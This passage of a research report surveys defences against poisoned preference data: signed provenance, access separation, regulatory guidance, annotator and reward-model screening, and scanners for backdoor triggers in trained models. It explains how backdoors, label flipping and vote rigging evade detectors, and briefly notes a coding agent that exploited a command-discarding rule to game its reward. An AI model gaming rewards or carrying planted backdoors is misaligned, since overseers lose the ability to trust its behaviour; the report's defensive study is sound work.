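Finally, a program can record a processing step in a signed statement that gives the digests of the inputs, the outputs and the code. Software developers already have standards for this. According to *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), in-toto links signed statements about successive steps, and SLSA grades how far a user can trust the record of how a program was built. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extended the idea to whole machine-learning pipelines and tried a prototype on two of them.

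### One preference pair from label to training

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about subletting and marks the first as better. Their device puts the prompt, both answers, the label, the annotator's ID and the time in one record, and signs it with a key that only this annotator holds. The storage system checks the signature, saves the record and adds its digest to the log.

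Next, a filter removes duplicates and private details. In this pair it deletes a landlord's phone number. The edited text no longer matches the annotator's signature, so the filter saves it as a new record and keeps the original. The filter also signs a statement containing the digests of both versions and of its own code.

An engineer then selects the pairs for version 12 of the dataset and builds a Merkle tree over them. A colleague checks the selection and signs the root. When training begins, the training program recalculates the root from the data it loads and stops if the two roots differ. Otherwise it trains the model and signs a statement that links the root to the finished checkpoint.

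| Step | Check | Change it would reveal | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The annotator's signature, when the record arrives | Someone reversed the label on the way to storage | The annotator lied, or the labelling screen swapped the answers |
| Storage | The log, against a copy held elsewhere | An intruder edited or deleted a saved pair | An intruder added new pairs with a stolen key |
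| Filtering | An independent rerun of the filter on the originals | The filter's operator changed labels or dropped extra pairs by hand | The approved filter contains a harmful rule |
| Dataset version | The signature on the root, and each pair's digest in the filter's output | Someone slipped in a pair that never went through the filter | The engineer chose a skewed selection of genuine pairs |
| Training | The root, recalculated from the loaded data | Someone swapped the files after approval | The training code reverses labels after the check |

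The log is necessary even though every pair is signed, because deleting a pair leaves the other signatures valid. An attacker can skew a dataset by deleting well-chosen honest pairs, without forging anything.

Gan and Ghodsi describe another kind of hash that would make part of the filtering check easier. A lattice hash adds up the digests of individual records, so the order of the records doesn't matter and the totals for two separate groups add up to the total for both:

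$$H(\text{kept}) + H(\text{removed}) = H(\text{original})$$

If a filter only drops records, and each record keeps its original number, an auditor can use this equation to confirm that nobody edited or inserted a pair. The equation does not show whether the filter dropped the right records.

An attacker could change a file between its last check and its use, so Gan and Ghodsi's system verifies data as they arrive in GPU memory. Each record has its own digest, so the check still works when training shuffles data from several suppliers. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Their system was up to 269 times faster than the CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. A preference dataset of tens of thousands of text pairs is far smaller than GPT2-XL, so hashing time is a poor reason to leave it unchecked.

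Changes inside the training program are harder to rule out. Atlas uses trusted hardware, which can provide evidence of what software is running on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which a developer could use to show, without revealing the data, that a training run used the data they declared.

### What a valid signature leaves open

All these checks cover only what happened to a record after someone signed it, so a signed false label passes every one of them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance as automatic proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements. Finding false labels requires methods that examine the content of the data. Once a developer catches a dishonest annotator, though, signatures help trace every pair that person signed and every model trained on those pairs.

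Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that whoever signs a dataset is trustworthy and has kept their key safe. A thief with the key can sign anything in its owner's name. The attackers who published the malicious versions of LiteLLM appear to have used a maintainer's account in a similar way. The owner can revoke a stolen key, but nobody can then tell the genuine signatures from the forged ones unless a log shows when each was made. Sigstore reduces the risk by issuing signing certificates that expire within minutes, so a thief must take over the owner's login instead. Its public log also lets the owner spot signatures they never made.

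Revoked keys are common. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that 18.5% of the signatures added to PyPI in 2023 depended on a revoked key. Some owners may have had their keys stolen, and others may have replaced them on schedule.

Legitimate changes to the data, such as filtering, cause a different problem. The annotator signed the original text, but the model trains on the filtered version. A signature added at the filtering step shows only who ran the filter, and an operator who tampered with the output could still sign it. To verify the output, someone has to rerun the filter on the same input and get the same result.

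In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often an outsider could repeat the process used to make quantized models, which are compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Publishers sign the full-size model, but many people run a compressed version made by someone else. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these compressed files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its publisher had made the files for an outsider to repeat the process under the researchers' protocol, partly because the file format has no place for some of the details.

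Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight of the files from the published information, but could recreate only one exactly. After adding two missing details about the compression, they recreated seven on one common type of processor. But when they recalculated a set of calibration statistics instead of using the publisher's copy, tiny numerical differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in one model.

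Preference data could have the same problem. A filter that removes exact duplicates should give the same result on any computer, but one that uses an AI classifier to score each pair might not, because small differences between computers could push a borderline pair over the threshold. Saving the scores and including their digest in the signed statement would let an auditor repeat the final selection, though the auditor would still have to trust the scores.

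The statement must also list everything the step depended on. If a filter reads its banned words from a separate file and the statement covers only the code, someone can edit the word list without changing any recorded digest. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* notes that these dependency lists are often wrong, and that omitting a dependency can lead to a decision based on the result of a different computation.

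### Dividing up access

Separation of duties means that nobody can make an important change alone. In the subletting example, the labelling tool could add records but not edit old ones. The filter could read the originals and write only to a new location. The training job could read the approved version but not change it, so an intruder who hijacked the training cluster could tamper with the training run but could not use the job's password to rewrite the stored labels.

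A discussion outline from NIST (2026) gives similar advice under the heading of least privilege. It suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts (logins that programs use) to particular datasets, models and computers. If several programs share an account, an investigator who finds a suspicious change cannot tell which program made it.

Code that grades answers needs as much protection as the labels, because one altered line can affect the reward for every answer in a run. A second engineer can review each change, and the team can run the old and new graders on the same saved answers. If 30 of 10,000 answers switch from fail to pass, a person can read all 30. The signed statement for the training run should then include the grader's digest, which would reveal a later substitution.

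Review can miss a malicious change because the saved answers may contain nothing like the behaviour it would reward. It can also miss honest mistakes that look reasonable. Cursor's coding agent learned to exploit a rule for discarding invalid commands, and a reviewer might well have approved that rule. Somebody therefore also has to watch what the model does after the change.

These controls slow people down, and two colleagues working together can defeat them. A company that updates its model every five hours can automate signature checks but probably cannot have a person approve every batch of data. It could reserve human approval for changes to filters and graders, which happen less often. Insider sabotage is a realistic concern. Gan and Ghodsi cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged internal models. None of the poisoning experiments described so far tested separation of duties, so the argument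 for it comes from general security practice.

### Government guidance

Much of the subletting example follows *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It explicitly covers RLHF data. The agencies recommend that developers sign original data, that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision, and that the database record each lasting change as a new entry. They also advise checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. New user feedback should get the same protection as other training data.

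Some public image datasets consist of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. The agencies also say in their guidance that enough control to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. A digest published with each link lets users discard anything that has changed. This doesn't work for text that developers collect directly from the web, because there is no approved original to compare it with.

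Adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, as the agencies suggest, would not have stopped the 250-document backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. An attacker could also change a model gradually by submitting a few false ratings before each update, although the agencies treat gradual change as probable drift and abrupt change as the likelier sign of an attack.

Since 2025, NIST has been preparing more detailed instructions in the form of overlays, which adapt selected security measures, called controls, from its SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. The project was first named Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The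 project is still about ordinary AI systems.

NIST plans five volumes. IR 8605 will explain the method, and four companions will cover predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). NIST had not released any of them, even as a public draft, when it updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, in October. The page has only a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline from January 2026.

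NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the outline moved the target for the first two volumes to the end of June 2026 and set 2027 for finishing the series. The outline concentrates on predictive AI, and its examples are machine maintenance and the screening of job applicants. Developers who use RLHF will probably find more of what they need in 8605B and 8605C. For now they can use the outline's provisional list of controls, which includes provenance, control of configuration changes and limits on who may make those changes.

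### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some protection against poisoning, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. It explicitly covers data poisoning, as well as model poisoning through components that somebody else trained. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, which is close to what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' reactions.

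These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards as one reason for the changes. Systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

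Article 15 does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other method. Its general cybersecurity duty refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder better than an authorised annotator who deliberately enters false labels. The sentence on data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised parties, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to intruders and annotators alike. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and in the separate ones for general-purpose models, and argued for bringing the law's terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

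### How many developers sign their work

The best available measurement of signing is old and covers models rather than training data. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined about 2 million changes that users made to models on Hugging Face in 2023. Users had signed 1,240 of them, or roughly 0.1%, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid. A valid signature covered only one change, so the rest of the model's history could be unsigned.

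Tools have improved since then. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented a common format for signing models. NVIDIA uses it for the models in its NGC catalogue, with one signature covering a list of digests for all of a model's files. OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the format, describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically during upload. IBM has released signatures for its Granite models. These examples show that large publishers can sign models, but not how many others do so or how many users check the signatures.

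Better tools alone may not get people to sign their files. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a registry's own rules had the clearest effect on signing rates. Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires signatures, had 97.1% of its files signed in 2023, while none of the other three registries exceeded 2%. High-profile attacks and new government recommendations had no visible effect. A company that buys preference data could set a similar rule for its suppliers by refusing unsigned batches.

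It is not known how many developers sign their training data. The closest figures are for documentation, which is easier to produce than signatures and proves less. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* reports a survey in which 83% of organisations said they recorded where their foundation models came from, and nearly one in five had no formal documentation. A vendor's report, *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption*, counted 0.46 explicitly tracked datasets per model. These figures are weak evidence about AI laboratories, whose practices may be quite different from those of the businesses that use their models.

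## Screening feedback before training

Developers cannot detect dishonest labels from digital signatures, so they also have to examine the data and the behaviour of the people who supply it. The NSA and its partner agencies advise developers to look for anomalies while preparing data and to clean the data again before every training run. How much this helps depends on how many false records a filter catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags.

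### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 records contains 250 poisoned ones. A detector catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It finds about 238 poisoned records and misses about 12, but also flags about 10,000 honest ones. About 2.3% of the roughly 10,200 flagged records are poisoned.

In general, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

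$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the share of poisoned records caught and $f$ the share of honest records flagged. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.024%, or one honest record in 4,200. Real detectors can do about as badly as the one in the example. The AI auditor that Lai and colleagues ran on agent transcripts, with one correct flag out of 22, had a precision of 4.5%.

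Reviewing 10,200 flagged records at two minutes each would take 340 hours. The developer could instead delete them all and lose only 1% of the honest data. This is reasonable if the detector's mistakes are spread evenly across the dataset, but they may mostly affect records with unusual subjects or opinions. A flag is also far too weak a basis for accusing an annotator, because it has only a 2.3% chance of being right.

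Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged records would leave about 326 alarms, 69% of them real, and raise the number of missed records to about 24. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of two models trained on similar data.

### Checks on annotators

When several people label the same pair of responses, a developer can look for annotators who often disagree with the rest. This catches careless workers and crude attackers, but it misses annotators who coordinate their false labels or give them only rarely. It also requires paying for several labels per pair.

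Honest annotators also disagree often, which makes a single false label hard to notice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In Wu's experiment, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

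Developers can also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary tasks. These should expose people who answer without reading the material, as some do. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe contractors flooding a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems with gibberish, wrong information and AI-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many were still paid.

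Annotators who lie selectively are harder to catch with known-answer questions. If an annotator lies on a random 5% of pairs, the chance of answering 20 such questions honestly is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the annotator lies about only one subject and no test question covers it, the check won't detect the lies. Known-answer questions also need clear-cut answers, which many preference judgments don't have.

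Showing annotators some items twice tests whether their answers are consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This method can identify people who answer at random, but not an attacker who follows a fixed rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, because that person's answers will be perfectly consistent.

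Screening also has to tolerate a good deal of inconsistency before flagging a rater as suspicious. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harmfulness ratings each person gave, on a 100-point scale, to three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. People who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

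### Checks on accounts and timing

Ordinary users rarely rate the same answer, so a developer has to compare their overall patterns. The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models and the votes produce a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested a statistic that grows as a user's votes become less typical:

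$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

Here $x_i$ is the user's $i$-th vote and $P$ is the probability of that vote according to past data from honest users. The researchers simulated many honest users and flagged any real user whose $T$ was higher than about 99% of the simulated values. This threshold wrongly flags about 1% of honest users.

The test caught attackers who promoted one model and otherwise voted at random, but missed those whose other votes followed the public ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports the same weakness and adds that spreading votes over several accounts makes detection harder. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking exposed people who copied it, but adding more noise to the ranking also made it less useful to everyone else. A developer that keeps its rating data private gives attackers less to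 imitate.

Those tests used the content of the votes but not their timing. A sudden burst of similar ratings on one subject can reveal a coordinated campaign, but a news story or a new product feature can also cause such a burst. An attacker can also avoid a burst by spreading the ratings over several weeks.

Shared devices, payment details or network addresses can link accounts that belong to one person, but they can also link honest people in the same household or office. Identity checks strengthen this signal, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for data-labelling work. If each purchased account carries a different real person's details, a search for shared details may find no link. In an experiment, a person in this trade began opening an account on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, with someone else's phone number. The experiment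 ended when Outlier asked for photo ID, so it does not show whether the check would have blocked the account.

### Comparing labels with reward models

A developer can score both answers in each pair with a reward model trained on other data, then flag labels that disagree with the scores. This works even when each pair has only one label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including this one, on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

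| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six reward models vote; remove flagged pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models vote; reverse flagged labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges; remove flagged pairs | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs that most of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on every dataset. The scores came from a seventh reward model, which may favour this method, but GPT-4o also judged answers from models trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than those from models trained on the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of cases. With four other base models, the method raised the score in 11 of 16 tests.

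Reversing the flagged labels did worse because not all of them were backwards. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a vague or empty prompt and some of the labels were correct.

Yeh and Li did not plant any attacks, so these tests measured the benefit of removing ordinary noise. They also had no verified labels to compare with, so they could not say how many bad records each method caught or how many good ones it discarded.

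*PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that the researchers had not altered. At that rate, flagging every disagreement would produce 229,000 alarms per million pairs even without an attack. The researchers also reversed 20% of training labels at random and had their method estimate, during training, how likely each label was to be false. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen reversed label received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unaltered one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

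Counting disagreements per annotator is more informative than judging single records, but it is still unreliable for detecting annotators who falsify only a few labels. Suppose honest annotators disagree with the reward model on 22.9% of pairs. Someone who reverses a random 5% of their labels will disagree on about 25.6%. Over 1,000 pairs, that is two standard deviations above the honest average, so about one honest annotator in 40 would look as suspicious by chance alone, and differences in taste would increase that number.

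An attacker may be able to poison preference data using only correct labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested six detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generators, where the pictures were subtly altered but the labels were right. When the detectors wrongly flagged 1% of clean pairs, none caught more than 6.4% of the poisoned pairs. At 5%, the best caught 23.8%. In the million-record example, the best detector at the 1% rate would find 16 of the 250 poisoned records among about 10,000 alarms. Its AUROC was 0.81, so a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a large dataset requires.

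People did no better on those images. In a blind test of 120 poisoned pairs, annotators confirmed the intended label for 92% and flagged only one pair as odd. Agreement checks would have kept most of the poisoned pairs. Images can hide changes that text cannot, so these figures may not apply to chatbots. But in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

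### Estimating each record's influence

Some filters screen records by how they affect training. The simplest discards the records with the highest loss, on the theory that false ones are harder to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than choosing at random. The paper found that refusals are easier to learn than full answers, so the poisoned examples did not have unusually high loss.

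Influence functions ask a more precise question, which is how the model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs would change if one training record counted slightly more. The estimate for record $d$ is

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

where $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of that record's loss, $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A positive value means that the record makes the model worse on the trusted pairs. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

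In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B and trained on 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. The AUROC for detecting the reversed labels was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. With 100,000 records, the calculation took about 11 hours.

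In the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 records with the most harmful estimated influence to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Influence estimates are therefore useful for cleaning data, but honest mistakes make an attack difficult to find. If 13% of a million labels are honest mistakes, a detector of wrong labels will mostly find those 130,000 errors instead of the 250 poisoned records.

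The developer also has to know what to look for. Min and colleagues built one trusted set of concise, helpful answers to find bias toward length and another of objective answers to find bias toward flattery. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but the AUROC fell to 0.62 when the researchers took the pairs from a different dataset. A backdoor would be even harder to find, because trusted pairs without the trigger might show no harm from the poisoned records.

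Developers can also use trusted data to check whether something is wrong with a dataset as a whole. Wu detected random flips in 10% of labels by statistically comparing several reward models trained on the flipped labels with models trained on the original ones. The test requires a reference dataset known to be clean, which few developers have, and it does not identify which records are false.

### Honest disagreement and drift

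Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then kept the more consistent half of the annotators and simulated verdicts by groups of five.

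The excluded half rated content as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. A campaign to make dangerous requests seem acceptable would push ratings in the same direction, but there is no evidence that these people were dishonest. The measure may even penalise careful judgment, because someone who rates every self-harm prompt as dangerous will vary less than someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

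Data drift, a change in the data over time, can also resemble an attack. If a chatbot launches in a new country, its users may ask about different subjects and prefer different answers. Drift can also be sudden, as in one of the NSA guidance's examples, where a data source switches from miles to kilometres. New instructions to annotators could change the labels just as suddenly. A developer can narrow down the cause by giving current annotators some old pairs. If their labels match the earlier ones, the change probably came from the prompts rather than the annotators' standards. This test would not expose an annotator who lies only about a subject missing from the old pairs.

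Screening that treats dissent as an error can remove minority views from the data even when there is no attack. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences, and recommends recording that disagreement. It is often lost in practice because developers commonly train on the majority label. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

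Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a range of opinions. This improved the AUROC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. A developer could use such a model to predict where annotators will disagree, and investigate dissent mainly on the other pairs. But scrutinizing close calls less would also help an attacker. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in quality, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest labels. Screening is weakest on these close calls, which is one reason to combine it with training methods that tolerate some false labels, such as those Yang and colleagues tested.

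## Testing a trained model for poisoning and recovering from it

Some false records will get past any screen, so a developer also has to examine the trained model. The tests available depend on which parts of the system the tester can access. A developer that ran RLHF can check both the reward model and the final model. DPO produces no separate reward model, and a team that downloads a chat model usually gets only the final weights. A customer who uses a model through an online service sees only its answers.

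| Check | What the tester needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted preference pairs | The reward model's scores | A general shift in what the model prefers |
| Features inside the reward model | Its weights, and labelled examples of the trigger at work | Pairs on which that trigger has reversed the preference |
| Benchmarks | The final model's answers | Lost ability, but rarely a dormant backdoor |
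| Trying many possible triggers | The final model's answers, and a behaviour to look for | Inputs that produce the behaviour, planted or not |
| Searching for memorised poison | The final model's weights | The trigger, if the model repeats its training data |
| Comparison with another model | Both models' weights | Words or subjects on which the two differ |

### Inside the reward model

False preference labels affect the reward model first, so a developer can test that model on pairs of responses that trusted people have already ranked. Rando and Tramèr's experiment showed that this test finds little if the attacker used a trigger.

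*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) checks for problems in the model's internal activity. The researchers altered answer pairs without changing which answer was better, by paraphrasing the answers, adding stock phrases such as a warning or a reassurance, or inserting a backdoor trigger. They kept the cases where the reward model changed its preference. They tested four reward models, including one from Rando and Tramèr's work that had been trained on data that was 10% poisoned.

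To detect the altered pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. For each pair they calculated

$$d = \big|\,z(x,y_w) - z(x,y_l)\,\big|$$

where $z$ is the list of feature values for an answer, and trained a classifier on $d$. On HH-RLHF it distinguished triggered pairs from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy. A classifier that used the raw internal activity reached 54.3%, little better than guessing.

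The classifier learned from labelled examples of the trigger activating the backdoor, so this result does not show that a developer could find an unknown one. Unstable preferences are also poor evidence of tampering, because paraphrases and stock phrases reversed the preferences of the three reward models that nobody had deliberately poisoned.

The method is more useful once a developer knows the trigger. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated most corrected 95.1% of the reversed preferences on HH-RLHF and kept 95.6% of ordinary ones correct, without retraining the reward model. A second method, which learns a correction to the score, did better against most of the other alterations but fixed only 21.3% of the triggered pairs. Neither method repairs a language model already trained on the corrupted scores.

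### Why a better score proves little

Benchmarks are the most common test of a final model, and an attacker can use them to make poisoned data attractive. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker offers a dataset that raises a model's benchmark score and plants a backdoor. The researchers tested this on Qwen and Gemma models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, mostly through supervised fine-tuning, and poisoned 2% to 10% of the data.

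The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs. In the simplest scenario, the attacker poisoned only the training data, not the benchmark. Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 61.3% to 63.6%, while the trigger produced the planted answer 95.8% of the time. The model had learned the task from the unpoisoned records, and testing it on the clean benchmark did not reveal the backdoor.

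In other scenarios the attacker poisoned the benchmark's own test questions, and the developer trained on them or on AI-written variations. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after variations that closely resembled the originals were removed.

Two common filters also failed. The first flags improbable text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU records and none in the other two tasks. The second flags records with high loss, but the poisoned records had lower loss than the clean ones. Flagging low-loss records instead would have separated the two groups almost perfectly here, but a developer would not know in advance whether to flag high or low loss.

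The researchers ran each configuration once and did not test whether real developers would adopt such data. Backdoors were also much weaker under DPO, although benchmark scores still rose. Even so, a better score is not evidence that the training data were clean.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A 2024 competition compared ways of finding backdoors planted through RLHF. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters, each poisoned at a rate of 25% with a different trigger. Twelve teams made valid submissions. One team recovered a trigger exactly, and another found an input that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but drew out worse answers.

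The contestants had help that a real defender would probably lack. The organisers supplied a clean reward model to score harmful answers and gave hints about the triggers. The two best teams compared the five models to see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. Rando and colleagues think a defender is unlikely to have several such closely related models.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this help. The benchmark, released in July, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy, and does not know whether anyone poisoned the model. The planted behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and being negative in general or about one person.

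The team tested four methods. One, a token look-up, took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. The researchers had put the real trigger on the list and tested it in the position used during training. The search already requires 3.6 million answers per model, and there are 576 million possible two-token triggers from the same list.

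The other three methods use gradients to construct an input that produces the behaviour. They never recovered the planted trigger and instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training without using a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the look-up. On one poisoned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. On a Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens reversed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In two other cases, so many random tokens worked that the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself abnormal. This is a good reason not to release the model, but it is weak evidence that someone poisoned it deliberately.

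To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they took a number from the model's internal activity that indicates how strongly it is inclined to refuse. They then calculated $\sigma_1$, which measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the way that number depends on the weights. For each candidate $c$ they compared

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

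A planted trigger tends to bypass the model's refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false alarms and almost no real triggers. The paper gives a threshold of 0.70 elsewhere, so the filter still needs to be tested on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

The backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matched clean models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%, falling in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rising in those trained to be negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they measured them against clean copies that the defender they assume does not have.

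### Scanners that use other evidence

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting poisoned training examples from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples and repeat them when given only the opening markers of their chat format. The scanner collects 510 outputs, extracts recurring fragments and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. It often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one can activate the backdoor.

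The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had used supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to poisoned preference labels. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked poisoned data in one of their own backdoored models and found that only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several.

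Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. They tested this on two of the poisoned models from the 2024 competition, using 518 groups of prompts written without knowledge of the triggers. The method scored 0.88 and 0.91 for ranking the relevant groups, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.31. On a model with a fixed hostile reply, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method produces a list of subjects to investigate, and a person still has to find the backdoor.

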